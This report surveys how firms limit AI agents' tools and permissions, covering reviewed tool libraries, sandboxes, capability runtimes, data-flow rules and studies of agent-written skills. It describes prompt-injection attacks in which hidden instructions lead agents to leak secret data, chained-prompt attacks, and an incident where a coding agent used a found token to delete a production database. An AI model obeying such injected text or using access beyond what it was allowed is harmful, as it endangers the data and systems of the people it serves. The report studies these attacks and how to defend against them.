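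Of the 44 tools in the library that Amazon deployed, 42 passed this strict test. The team also used the other two, since tools that failed the test missed only one to three of roughly 200 cases. A reviewed tool can thus have faults, but here the reviewers knew about them and accepted them. Most of the remaining errors came from situations that the procedure did not cover or described ambiguously. An experimental run with a clearer procedure and more labelled cases reached 99.9%.

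The tools also made the agent faster and more accurate. In production, median time per alarm fell by 42% when the sub-agent called tools instead of writing code. Because each tool returns a short answer, the main agent could then call the tools itself, without a sub-agent to process the results. In a controlled comparison on 1,500 past alarms, using the same model for both versions, this change cut the median time by a further 62%. The error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. The code-writing agent had sometimes checked a similar but wrong measurement, or reached the right conclusion and then reported it incorrectly.

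The best evidence for traceability comes from three faults in Amazon's data systems. In one, a field had a different type in the live system than in the test system. Code that the agent wrote at runtime had silently adapted to the difference, whereas the fixed tool failed the same way every time, which led the team to the cause. In another, a data source switched from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75, and a monitoring agent detected the change in the tool's logged results. In the third, a tool passed all its tests even though its data source counted every event to date and the procedure referred only to events still active. The monitoring agent later detected that the tool was returning "true" too often.

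When a tool needs repair, the pipeline produces a new version, which must pass the separate test cases and a manual review before the live agent can use it. Restoring the old version takes only a configuration change. Since deployment, the agent has used the tools on more than 5,000 alarms, and the team has not had to reverse an update.

But the live agent can still write code. If a tool is missing or fails with an error, the sub-agent writes its own code for that one check, as before. The team trained the agent for this by disabling some of its tools in most practice runs and all of them in the rest. With every tool disabled, it reached 96.9% accuracy, statistically no different from the 97.2% of an agent that never had any. The fallback keeps the docks running, but it lets unreviewed code decide some of the checks. The procedure still limits which actions can follow.

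This evidence comes from one application, which has a stable written procedure and many past cases. It supports reviewing tools for repeated work, but has little bearing on an agent such as Live-SWE-agent, which deals with a different fault in each piece of software.

### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would set stricter limits on agents that write code. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems on five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it picks a tool and its arguments, and at the fourth it also decides which steps to take and when to stop. People decide which functions exist at all four of these levels. At the fifth, the model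 creates and runs new code, and the system is in control.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. At the four lower levels, developers determine what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can open security holes that its developers did not foresee. Individually safe steps can also combine into a harmful sequence. They cite a Cold War false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error only by checking other warning systems. They found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy to outweigh these dangers. A second 2025 paper, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also argues against full autonomy.

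Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human abilities. They are replying to two arguments for full autonomy. One is that fully autonomous agents would help people understand human intelligence and might make up for human error. The other is that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous by nature and could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change.

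Neither view applies much to parsers and debugging scripts, where the case for self-written code is more modest. Live-SWE-agent benefited slightly from making tools, but those results appeared after Mitchell and colleagues wrote. Their evidence is a review of products and earlier research, organised by values such as privacy and safety. It identifies ways autonomy could cause harm but does not measure how often it does.

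How much Mitchell and colleagues' proposal would forbid depends on a definition that changes within the paper. In the ranking, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code. That would cover Live-SWE-agent, the accounts assistant with `run_python` and even Amazon's fallback. Elsewhere, they object to agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a well-built sandbox would not fit that description. This narrower reading is easier to defend, and it fits their call for clear boundaries and reliable ways to override an agent. But it would allow agents to write tools nobody has reviewed, as long as something else limits what those tools can do.

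### Singapore's advice on tool access

In January 2026, Singapore published official guidance for companies that use agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's ministry for digital development (MDDI), presented the guidance as the first of its kind. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, updated it in May.

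The tool recommendations in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) are close to what advocates of a reviewed set want. The framework recommends giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires, and letting it contact only MCP servers on a list of trusted ones. For example, a coding assistant with access to up-to-date software documentation may not need general web search. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software, which can make a tool impossible to call, to the weaker safeguard of telling the agent in a prompt not to use it.

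IMDA also wants a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions. Organisations should log what their agents do, tie each agent's identity to someone accountable, and define which changes to a system need a new review. The system should refuse by default any new kind of action that no approval policy covers. Applied strictly, that rule would stop the accounts assistant from using a new bank-payment tool until someone had decided who must approve it.

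The framework combines tool lists with other controls. IMDA defines the range of an agent's actions by its tools and its permissions on them, and notes that an agent with a computer and a browser can do whatever a person could do with them. It recommends running an agent's code in a sandbox with limited access to networks and data. For OpenClaw, the personal agent that installs skills from ClawHub, it advises against giving a single agent unrestricted access or installing the software on devices that hold sensitive data.

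All of this is advice. IMDA writes mostly about what organisations "should consider", and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) also describes the framework as guidance. A company can make parts of it binding on its suppliers by contract, and IMDA suggests using contracts to settle security, performance and data protection. The accounts department could, for example, require the vendor of its remote `send_email` tool to announce every change to the code.

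### Slow and careless approvals

Critics of reviewed sets object that approval takes time and that people often approve without reading. The delay matters less for tools that will last longer. A firm can wait a day for someone to check a parser that it will use every year. But spending a minute on each tool that Live-SWE-agent would write over a 500-problem benchmark would take about 27 hours, and the agent would have no further use for most of them. Approving tools one by one is practical for a library like Amazon's, but hardly for scripts that an agent throws away.

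Carelessness is harder to assess. IMDA warns that people who receive too many requests stop paying attention, and that they over-trust a system that has been reliable so far. It also concedes that watching everything agents do is impractical at scale. It gives no figures for how common the problem is, but it lists signs of it, including very quick responses and a low *override rate*, the share of an agent's proposals that people reject or change. Both signs are ambiguous. A reviewer who approves 99 proposals out of 100 may be approving them without checking, or the agent may be good at its job. A firm would learn more by occasionally adding a deliberately faulty tool to the review queue.

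Companies try to reduce the number of requests that people review so that each gets more attention. Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, sorts its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake could do and whether it is reversible. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new permissions. IMDA reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates.

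Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets a user approve a shell command once for a whole project. It asks again if a later command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved a similar one. It also checks with the user the first time it connects to a new MCP server. This reduces interruptions, but the approved list is built from many quick decisions by people in the middle of other work.

Reviewing a tool before deployment helps here because the reviewer reads it once, away from the task, and doesn't have to approve every call. Amazon's reviewers can also use test results, which don't depend on anyone's attention. But Amazon had about 16,000 labelled cases for 44 tools. A firm that wants to install a stranger's skill may have none, so its reviewer has to judge the skill largely by reading it.

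## The case for limiting permissions instead of tools

A firm can review every line of a third-party skill before approving it, but an agent that also has a command shell can run far more than that skill. Advocates of permission limits would therefore apply the same limits whichever tools an agent uses. These would cover which files it can change, which network addresses and credentials it can use, how much money it can spend and what it can do in other people's systems.

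### The argument from general-purpose tools

The argument runs as follows.

1. A shell or interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it. Live-SWE-agent, for example, began with only a shell and wrote the rest of its tools.
2. The names on the tool list can therefore stay the same while the agent's possible behaviour changes with every script it writes.
3. Nobody can review those scripts in advance, and most are not worth reviewing one by one.
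4. To do harm, a script has to have some effect, such as deleting a file, sending a message or making a payment. A limit on effects covers every script, including those that nobody foresaw.

An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, illustrates this argument. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found an access token for Railway, the company's hosting provider, on a user's computer and used it to delete the production database with a single `curl` command. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the request carried a valid token, so Railway's system executed it like any other. Railway later recovered the data.

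The agent didn't need a tool for deleting databases, so a review of its tool list would not have shown that it could delete one. But it did need the token, which was meant for managing web domains but had authority over Railway's whole API, according to the founder Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A token that worked only for domains would have stopped the deletion, whatever command the agent wrote.

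Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PACE* against relying on vetting, even when someone has time for it, because a safe tool and a tool that leaks data can produce the same evidence during a review, and the reviewer then has to treat them alike. The researchers' system checks the effects of each call just before it runs. In tests on 1,167 paired cases, this check accounted for most of the gain in security.

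### Lists that do limit effects

The argument does not apply to an agent whose tools are all narrow, like the accounts assistant before it had an interpreter. As long as the code behind its two tools stays the same, removing `send_email` from its tool list is as effective as revoking its permission to send email.

Even so, a tool's name can't show whether a particular call is acceptable. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of email. A message based on a public document may be harmless, but one sent with the same tool may be dangerous if it draws on both a confidential file and a document written by an outsider.

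The argument is also weaker for an agent that writes code but can act only through listed tools, as in Docker's experimental `code-mode`. The agent calls `code-mode` with a list of MCP servers and a name for the new tool. Docker's gateway creates a sandbox with access to those servers' tools and registers the new tool for the session. When the agent calls the new tool, the agent's JavaScript runs in the sandbox and the gateway returns the result. According to Docker, the sandbox can reach the outside world only through MCP tools, which run in their own restricted containers. Docker (2025) reasons that the sandbox needs no other access, because the MCP layer already manages permissions for outside systems.

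Suppose the accounts assistant uses `code-mode` to write a tool that reads every unpaid invoice and emails each department its total. Nobody has reviewed the new tool, but `read_invoice` or `send_email` could already do each thing it does. However, the new tool can combine those actions in ways the reviewers never considered and perform them much faster, so a bug in its loop could send 5,000 emails.

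This protection also depends on which servers the agent can use. If one of them runs shell commands, the JavaScript can do whatever that shell can. The agent can also add servers from Docker's catalogue and write code that uses them. Docker calls `code-mode` "not yet reliable for general use" and leaves usage examples out of its documentation, so it illustrates a design but offers little evidence yet that the design works in practice.

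A tool list no longer limits what an agent can do once it includes a tool that can run arbitrary code with its own access to files, networks or credentials. Most coding agents have such a tool.

### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that write and install tools. Its guiding principle is that an agent may change what it can ask for without changing what it is allowed to affect. The runtime treats each agent as a process, as an operating system treats a running program, and keeps two separate records for it. The *action surface* lists the tools, skills and remote services the model can see. The *capabilities* are permissions, each for certain operations on a particular resource, such as reading the files in one folder. A capability can expire, run out after a set number of uses, or require a person's approval each time it is used.

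A process gets its authority from the *host*, the trusted software and people that run the system. The host grants capabilities at launch and can add more later. It can also set a ceiling for the current task, which applies even if the process has wider capabilities. A process can pass some of its authority to a child process, but never more than it has. A process also receives control of new objects that it creates for itself. A person's approval can't make up for a missing capability.

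Suppose the accounts assistant writes its parser for supplier statements and registers it as a tool. The runtime adds the parser to the action surface and leaves the capabilities as they were. In Zhang's notation, with Δ⁺ for "grows",

Δ⁺*A* ⇏ Δ⁺*C*

where *A* is the action surface and *C* is the process's authority over resources that already exist or lie outside the runtime. The arrow with a stroke means "does not imply".

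The parser's code runs in a restricted interpreter with one way out, a function called `libos.syscall`. When the parser asks to read a statement, the runtime checks six conditions:

admit = live ∧ capability ∧ ceiling ∧ approval ∧ budget ∧ primitive

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the process must still be running, hold a capability for that file, stay under the task's ceiling, have approval from a policy or a person, and have enough budget left. The request must also go through one of the runtime's *primitives*, the low-level operations that touch files, networks and other resources. If the parser then tries to delete the statement, the capability check fails, even though the tool is properly registered and its code is valid.

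Many systems check permissions in the wrapper around each tool, but a tool that the agent has just written may have no wrapper. Agent libOS checks permissions at the primitive operation, such as reading a file, so the same check applies to every tool that reads a file, whoever wrote it.

The runtime applies a separate test to data that leaves it. Each piece of data carries labels for its sensitivity and origin, and the host keeps a register of what each destination may receive. The runtime could therefore block an assistant from sending salary data even if the assistant has permission to send email. For some destinations, a person can approve sending one exact item once.

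Agent libOS limits the tools that an agent writes for its own interpreter, but it has more trouble with general-purpose programs. Git, which tracks changes to code, accepts options that can start other programs or choose new destinations. Zhang therefore provides narrow Git operations with their own capabilities, which an agent does not gain from permission to run `git` in a shell. But if the host also authorises a shell or another native program, that program can act with the full rights of the user's account, outside the runtime's checks. Zhang recommends running such programs in a container or virtual machine.

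Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks that included installing skills, registering new tools and starting child processes. It completed all 33 safely, with no wrongful refusals and no unauthorised effects among the 119 produced. Three simpler designs, including one that asked for confirmation in the tool's wrapper, each passed the safety test on only 13 tasks and let through 20 unauthorised effects. Zhang made these designs by removing parts of the runtime, so they don't represent rival products. Removing the approval step at the primitive caused no safety failures, so these tasks don't measure how much that step contributes.

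The scripts did not involve a model's judgement. In a separate test, a real model carried out four kinds of work three times each, including a refund on a customer website that contained a malicious instruction. All 12 runs were safe and successful. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A system that failed 22% of the time would still pass all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

### Sandboxes, credentials and spending caps

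A sandbox restricts a program from outside, so it works without anyone reading the program. But it covers only what runs inside it. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the sandboxed shell restricts shell commands, while the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the user's machine. To restrict those as well, a firm has to run all of Claude Code inside a sandbox. Even then, if the sandbox has network access, the agent can leak any data it can read.

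*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds the limit into a programming language instead. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes programs in a restricted form of Scala, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. To use files, a program requests a folder and receives a capability that is valid only inside one block of code. The compiler rejects any code that would keep the capability for use outside that block. Confidential files arrive in a wrapper, and the program can transform their contents only with *pure* functions, which can't write, send or print anything. An agent could use such a function to add up a confidential payroll, but the total would stay in the wrapper too.

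Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, many with hidden malicious instructions or direct requests for secrets. No secret appeared in the agent's output when the wrapper was on. Without it, no secret leaked in 98.5% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91.6% with MiniMax M2.5. The restriction had little effect on ordinary work. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 programming problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with normal tools, a difference of five problems. On customer-service tasks, three models did slightly better with TACIT, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. As with Agent libOS, the guarantee doesn't extend to external commands that a program starts, so TACIT relies on an allowlist for those.

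A sandbox on the firm's own machines can't control what happens inside a bank's or hosting company's systems, where an agent's authority depends on its credentials. However capable the agent is, it can't misuse a credential that nobody issued. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes working out new permissions for each task, which is feasible because an agent's task arrives as text that software can read. Docker's gateway supplies credentials only when a tool runs, so they don't sit in files on users' machines. According to daily.dev's summary of Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion, Railway now has an MCP server with short-lived tokens that cover only what the user agreed to.

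A short-lived token would probably have expired before the agent at PocketOS found it. Expiry gives less protection when an agent has just received a token for its current task, because the agent can do damage as quickly as in the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

Spending caps limit the size of a loss. If a firm gives the accounts assistant a payment card with a monthly limit of $1,000, the bank can refuse anything above that, whichever program makes the payment. The cap has to apply to total spending, because an agent could split a large payment into small ones, and it has to include spending by any helpers the agent starts. Agent libOS counts a child process's usage against its parents' budgets too, but those budgets cover resources such as calls, tokens, bytes and processing time. Zhang notes that they do not measure money, so a firm would still need its bank or payment provider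 to enforce a monetary cap.

### The cost of tracking data

Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, records which messages, files and tool results could have influenced each action. It then applies rules such as this one:

Deny(*a*) if ExternalSend(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*)

An action is *tainted* if it depends on untrusted input, either directly or through a chain of earlier events. FORGE traces secrets in the same way. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document with a hidden instruction, opens a confidential file and then tries to email an outsider. FORGE blocks the email because it depends on untrusted input, could contain secret data and is addressed to an outsider. In five trials of such an attack, GPT-4.1-mini sent the secret data every time with only a warning in its prompt. With FORGE, no attack succeeded, and a legitimate email still went through each time.

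The drawback was much greater on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while exposed to hidden instructions meant to redirect them. Palumbo and colleagues tested GPT-4o with several protections. Every version in the table also included a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added protection | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
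|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Short tool list chosen for each request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES data-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's own rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The FIDES rules, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), block any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. This rules out many ordinary tasks, such as reading an email and then replying to it. FORGE's own rules are more precise, checking whether the user asked for the effect and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source. They recovered more than half of the lost tasks with almost the same security.

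The short tool list stopped most attacks and let the agent complete more tasks than either set of data-flow rules, which is awkward for advocates of permission limits. But most of AgentDojo's tools are narrow, so restricting the tools also restricts the effects the agent can have. A filter that left the agent a shell would have limited those effects very little.

Other tests found smaller drops in task completion. *AGENTCAP* (2026) checks each tool call against permissions for the current request, and under attack its agents' completion rate was within 4.18 percentage points of that of unprotected agents. With *Bounded Agents* (2026), the rate fell by 8.6 points, even with simulated human approval for some blocked actions. FORGE raised scores on one customer-service benchmark, from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks. In those tasks, it enforced the airline's own rules on matters such as cancellations,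 so blocking a forbidden action probably also steered the agent towards the right answer.

Data-flow limits become more restrictive as work goes on, because anything made from sensitive data becomes sensitive too. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied this *label creep* in simulations without a language model. Dividing a task among more agents kept more of the work free of sensitive labels, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents. But adding agents creates more connections to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. Gregory and colleagues conclude that rearranging the agents isn't enough to solve the problem, and that these systems need a trusted way to remove labels.

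### Permissions that are too broad

Critics can reply that firms are bad at setting permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. Agents may add to the problem. In a test with 544 scenarios, six of 11 agents chose a tool with excessive authority more than 30% of the time. *SkillScope* (2026) found that 6,590 of 68,312 skills, almost 10%, did more or collected more than the task required.

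Advocates answer that software can set narrower permissions than a busy administrator would. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts short-lived permissions from the user's request and other context. A conventional program then checks the draft before any action takes effect. If an employee asks the accounts assistant to pay one invoice, the assistant might receive permission to make a single payment of that amount to that supplier.

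Limiting permissions helps only if the system granting them understands the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a task can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may lead the system to grant too much. It also recommends that researchers count wrongful refusals and the burden on users when comparing these systems, because a firm whose agent is often refused has an incentive to widen the agent's permissions again.

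### Harm within the permissions

An agent can also do damage without exceeding its permissions. If the accounts assistant may pay suppliers up to $1,000, it can pay a false invoice for $900. *Bounded Agents* reports that in 14 of the 18 attacks that got through, the attacker wanted the same type of action that the user's task required. For example, either the user or an attacker might want the agent to change a scheduled payment. Zhang also concedes that hostile text could lead an agent to take a harmful action that its permissions allow.

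More detailed rules can catch some of these cases. Checking where a recipient came from, as FORGE does, could stop a payment to an account number that appeared only in an email, but it would not help if the firm's own supplier record were wrong. For the errors that remain, advocates can limit the size of the loss or make the action reversible. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its interface so that deleted storage stays recoverable for 48 hours (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026), though a similar delay cannot recall an email that someone has already read.

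### Permitted tools in harmful combinations

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a report for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each step, but together the steps send confidential pay data to people who shouldn't have it. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites deliberate attacks of this kind, in which sequences of prompts that each looked almost harmless succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models.

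ChainCaps, the system that Jiang, Yang and colleagues built, gives every piece of data a set of places where it may still go. When a tool *t* turns inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the permitted destinations are

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

Here *B* is the set of allowed destinations for each piece of data, Pass(*t*) is the widest set allowed for the tool's output, and ∩ keeps only the destinations the sets share. If the salary data may only appear on the user's screen and the web figures may go anywhere, the summary may only appear on the screen, so ChainCaps blocks the email. However many tools the agent uses, it can't add a destination that one of the original sources lacked. An authorized person can approve a single exception.

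In tests on 82 tasks with five models, ChainCaps cut attack success rates from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. But on a harder set of harmless tasks, ChainCaps wrongly intervened 45% of the time, or 20% if it reset its tracking between tasks.

ChainCaps also depends on people describing well where each tool's data comes from, what the tool can affect and where its output may go. In one test, it blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, but only 27.3% with naive descriptions. A firm that adopts ChainCaps therefore still needs an accurate list of tools, and each entry must include more than a name and an argument format.

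Most of this tracking doesn't extend to what happens in the shell. Jiang, Yang and colleagues attribute their remaining failures to scripts and shell commands that moved data where ChainCaps couldn't track it. *AGATE* (2026) describes the same gap in agent harnesses, which can inspect a command before it runs but may miss what the resulting programs and remote services do. For an agent with a shell, a firm may need a cruder rule, such as cutting off network access for the rest of the session once the agent opens the salary file.

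## Do found and self-written tools improve results?

A firm that allows its agents only reviewed tools gives up any gains from tools they would have found or written themselves. The larger those gains, the more reason the firm has to accept unreviewed tools and rely on permission limits instead. Live-SWE-agent gained 3 to 5 percentage points from making its own scripts, but few studies compare tools that people chose with tools that agents found or wrote for the same tasks. Most of these studies are about skills, so their results apply only partly to executable tools.

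### What well-chosen skills add

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ready-made skills help agents. The benchmark has 87 tasks, such as finding flood risks in river data, each paired with *curated* skills, which people selected for that kind of task. An agent attempts each task three times with the skills and three times without them, and a program checks the output. Across 18 pairings of a model and a harness, the average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. Every pairing improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

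On the flood task, agents without skills improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With a curated skill that contained the US Geological Survey's standard method and the function calls it needs, they passed 68.5% of the time. The models could evidently program the calculation once they knew which one to use.

The gain also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Even curated skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some skills led the agent to use a needlessly heavy method or replaced a better one that it would have used without them. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1.

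Ordinary users would probably see smaller gains than these. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance, and Li and colleagues chose the skills from the top quarter of those they had rated. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

### Skills written without testing

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write the skills themselves. In the first session, they gave an agent a task, removed the curated skills and installed only Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill that explains how to write skills. They prompted the agent to write skills for this type of task without solving the task. In a second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with the new skills but without the first agent's reasoning.

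All three configurations in this test did worse than with no skills. Claude Opus 4.7 fell 8.1 points, from 43.0% to 34.9%; GPT-5.5 fell 11.3 points, from 46.8% to 35.5%; and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell 11.5 points, from 36.0% to 24.5%. With curated skills, the same configurations gained 18.2 to 24.8 points.

To find out why, the researchers read the records of runs with unusually large differences between conditions. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the new skills. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial, so writing skills could use up the time for the task. In one such trial, the first agent exported a 3D model correctly but left it in a temporary folder because it was prompted not to solve the task. The trial ended before the second agent produced anything.

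An agent that used a self-written skill could inherit its mistakes. One skill treated a 3D scan as being in millimetres and included a script to convert it. Both agents that received the skill ran the script and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand under the benchmark's original check. The check later changed to accept the millimetre reading as well, so it is less clear that the skill was mistaken. The biggest success, on a task about a web page whose layout kept shifting, was no more encouraging, because the self-written skill gave away the answers to that one task. It listed the page's faulty components and the elements that the check would inspect.

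This diagnosis leaves part of the drop unexplained. A skill that an agent never opens should not change the pass rate, yet GPT-5.5 and Gemini lost more than 11 points. Missing runs seem to count as failures, but they could account for only about one point of GPT-5.5's drop and three of Gemini's. The audited runs may not have been typical, since the researchers picked extreme cases, or something else in the set-up may have hurt the agents. Claude's runs used a higher reasoning setting than its baseline, which makes its drop harder to interpret.

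The first version of the paper, from February 2026, found a drop of only 1.3 points. The table shows the changes in this part of the study.

| | February 2026 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Tasks | 84 | 87 |
| Attempts per task | Five | Three |
| Who uses the skills | The agent that wrote them | A fresh agent |
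| Guidance on writing skills | A prompt | The skill-creator skill |
| Average change from no skills | −1.3 points | −10.3 points |

The models and the design both changed, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. The design seems the more likely cause. In the February version, the agent that wrote a skill then used it with its earlier reasoning still in context, so it was unlikely to overlook the skill. In the current version, a second agent has to notice the skill, judge from a short description that it is relevant, and open it.

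Jiang and colleagues, whose survey of skills relies on the February figures, attribute the drop to skills that contain wrong or overly specific advice. The later audit found some advice like that, but it suggests that skills going unread mattered at least as much. A drop of 1.3 points on 84 tasks is also only about one task, which is closer to "no benefit" than to "harm".

### Skills found in a large collection

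An agent in ordinary use doesn't receive the right skills with each task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) removed that help in stages. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks in a baseline without skills and five progressively harder settings with them. In the settings that added distracting skills or required a search, the agent ended up with five skills to choose from.

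| Setting | What the agent newly has to do | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load them all | Use the skills | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, loading optional | Decide which to load | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones | Tell them apart | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Search of the collection, curated skills included | Find them | 40.1% | 26.7% |
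| Search of the collection, curated skills removed | Adapt general skills | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | Work unaided | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude gained 20 points when it was given skills curated for the task and told to load them, and 3 points when it had to search a collection that contained no skills made for the task. It lost 12 of those 17 points before it had to search for anything. When Claude could choose whether to load the curated skills, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when distracting skills were added. Having to search reduced the gain by another 3.4 points, and removing the curated skills reduced it by 1.7 more. The remaining 3-point gain equals about two and a half tasks, so it could be due to chance.

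Qwen's losses fell in different places, and it scored slightly lower with skills than without them. So did a third model, Kimi K2.5, which scored 19.8% with skills and 21.8% without. Kimi loaded skills in 86% of runs with the curated set, but telling it to load them all did not raise its score (38.5% against 38.9%). It seems to have had trouble using the skills.

Better search would recover only some of this loss. The best method, in which the agent wrote several queries and inspected the results, put 65.5% of the curated skills among the top five, compared with 26.6% for keyword search alone. Even with perfect search, Claude would still have to choose from a mixture of skills, and its results fell most at that step.

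Liu and colleagues also question how realistic the curated skills are. Three skills written for a task about counting flood days together supply the data source, the web address of the flood thresholds and the code for counting. An agent is unlikely to find skills that fit its task so closely in a public registry. By this account, the curated score is an upper limit that a firm could approach only by preparing skills for work it expects.

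An agent can narrow the gap by rewriting the skills it finds. In one version of the study, the agent retrieved skills, made a first attempt at the task, judged the result without access to the official check, and combined the useful parts of those skills into a new one. With the curated skills in the collection, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%. With those skills removed, the rate went from 38.4% to 37.9%. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting makes relevant material more useful but can't make up for its absence.

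The method also worked on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks not designed with skills in mind. Claude passed 57.7% of the tasks without skills, 61.4% with skills it had retrieved and 65.5% after rewriting them. This is the best evidence here that open search can help an agent with ordinary technical work. However, some of the gain from rewriting may come from the agent having already worked on the task once.

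### Skills improved by repeated testing

In October 2026, self-written skills beat curated ones on SkillsBench. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves a skill over several rounds before anyone relies on it. The system practises on a training version of each task, and the researchers then test the finished skill on a separate version. The same model runs both the agent that attempts the task and the optimiser, a second agent that edits the skill.

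1. The first agent attempts the training task with the current skill, and the optimiser reads the record of what it did.
2. The optimiser identifies a cause of failure and writes one or two revised skills. For each, it predicts what will improve and states what result would prove it wrong.
3. The system scores the revised skills by running them. A separate session then reviews each one and rejects it if the change is empty, if agents never load the skill, or if it can't work as written.
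4. The optimiser chooses which version to build on, or stops. It can write at most four revisions per task.

The optimiser's own instructions are also a skill, and Skill∞ improves them in the same way, scoring each revision by how much it raises the quality of other skills. After one revision, the optimiser kept a new version that tied with the old one only if the record showed progress on the fault it was meant to fix. This reduced the share of tied versions it kept from 83% to 54%.

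The table shows results on 83 SkillsBench tasks, all with GPT-6 Luna in the Codex harness.

| Skills available | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Written by the agent during the run | 42.9% |
| None | 45.5% |
| Written with Anthropic's skill-creator, without human help | 48.0% |
| Improved by SkillEvolver, an earlier system | 54.5% |
| Improved by Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
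| Improved by Skill∞ with its revised instructions | 60.7% |

Repeated testing accounts for most of the improvement. With its original instructions, Skill∞ scored 10.4 points higher than using no skills, and revising the instructions added another 4.8. Untested skills again did slightly worse than no skills, by 2.6 points. This drop is close to the February result from SkillsBench, although GPT-6 Luna is newer than any model in either version of that study. The similarity supports the view that the two-session design, more than the newer models, caused the larger drop in SkillsBench.

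Skill∞'s lead over curated skills is only 3.6 tasks out of 83, and 2.6 of those come from the five mathematics tasks. Without those five, it would lead by about 1.3 points. Curated skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance, where experts' knowledge may be hardest to learn from failed attempts. But Skill∞ also led with another model (66.5% against 61.2%) and in another harness (56.9% against 53.3%).

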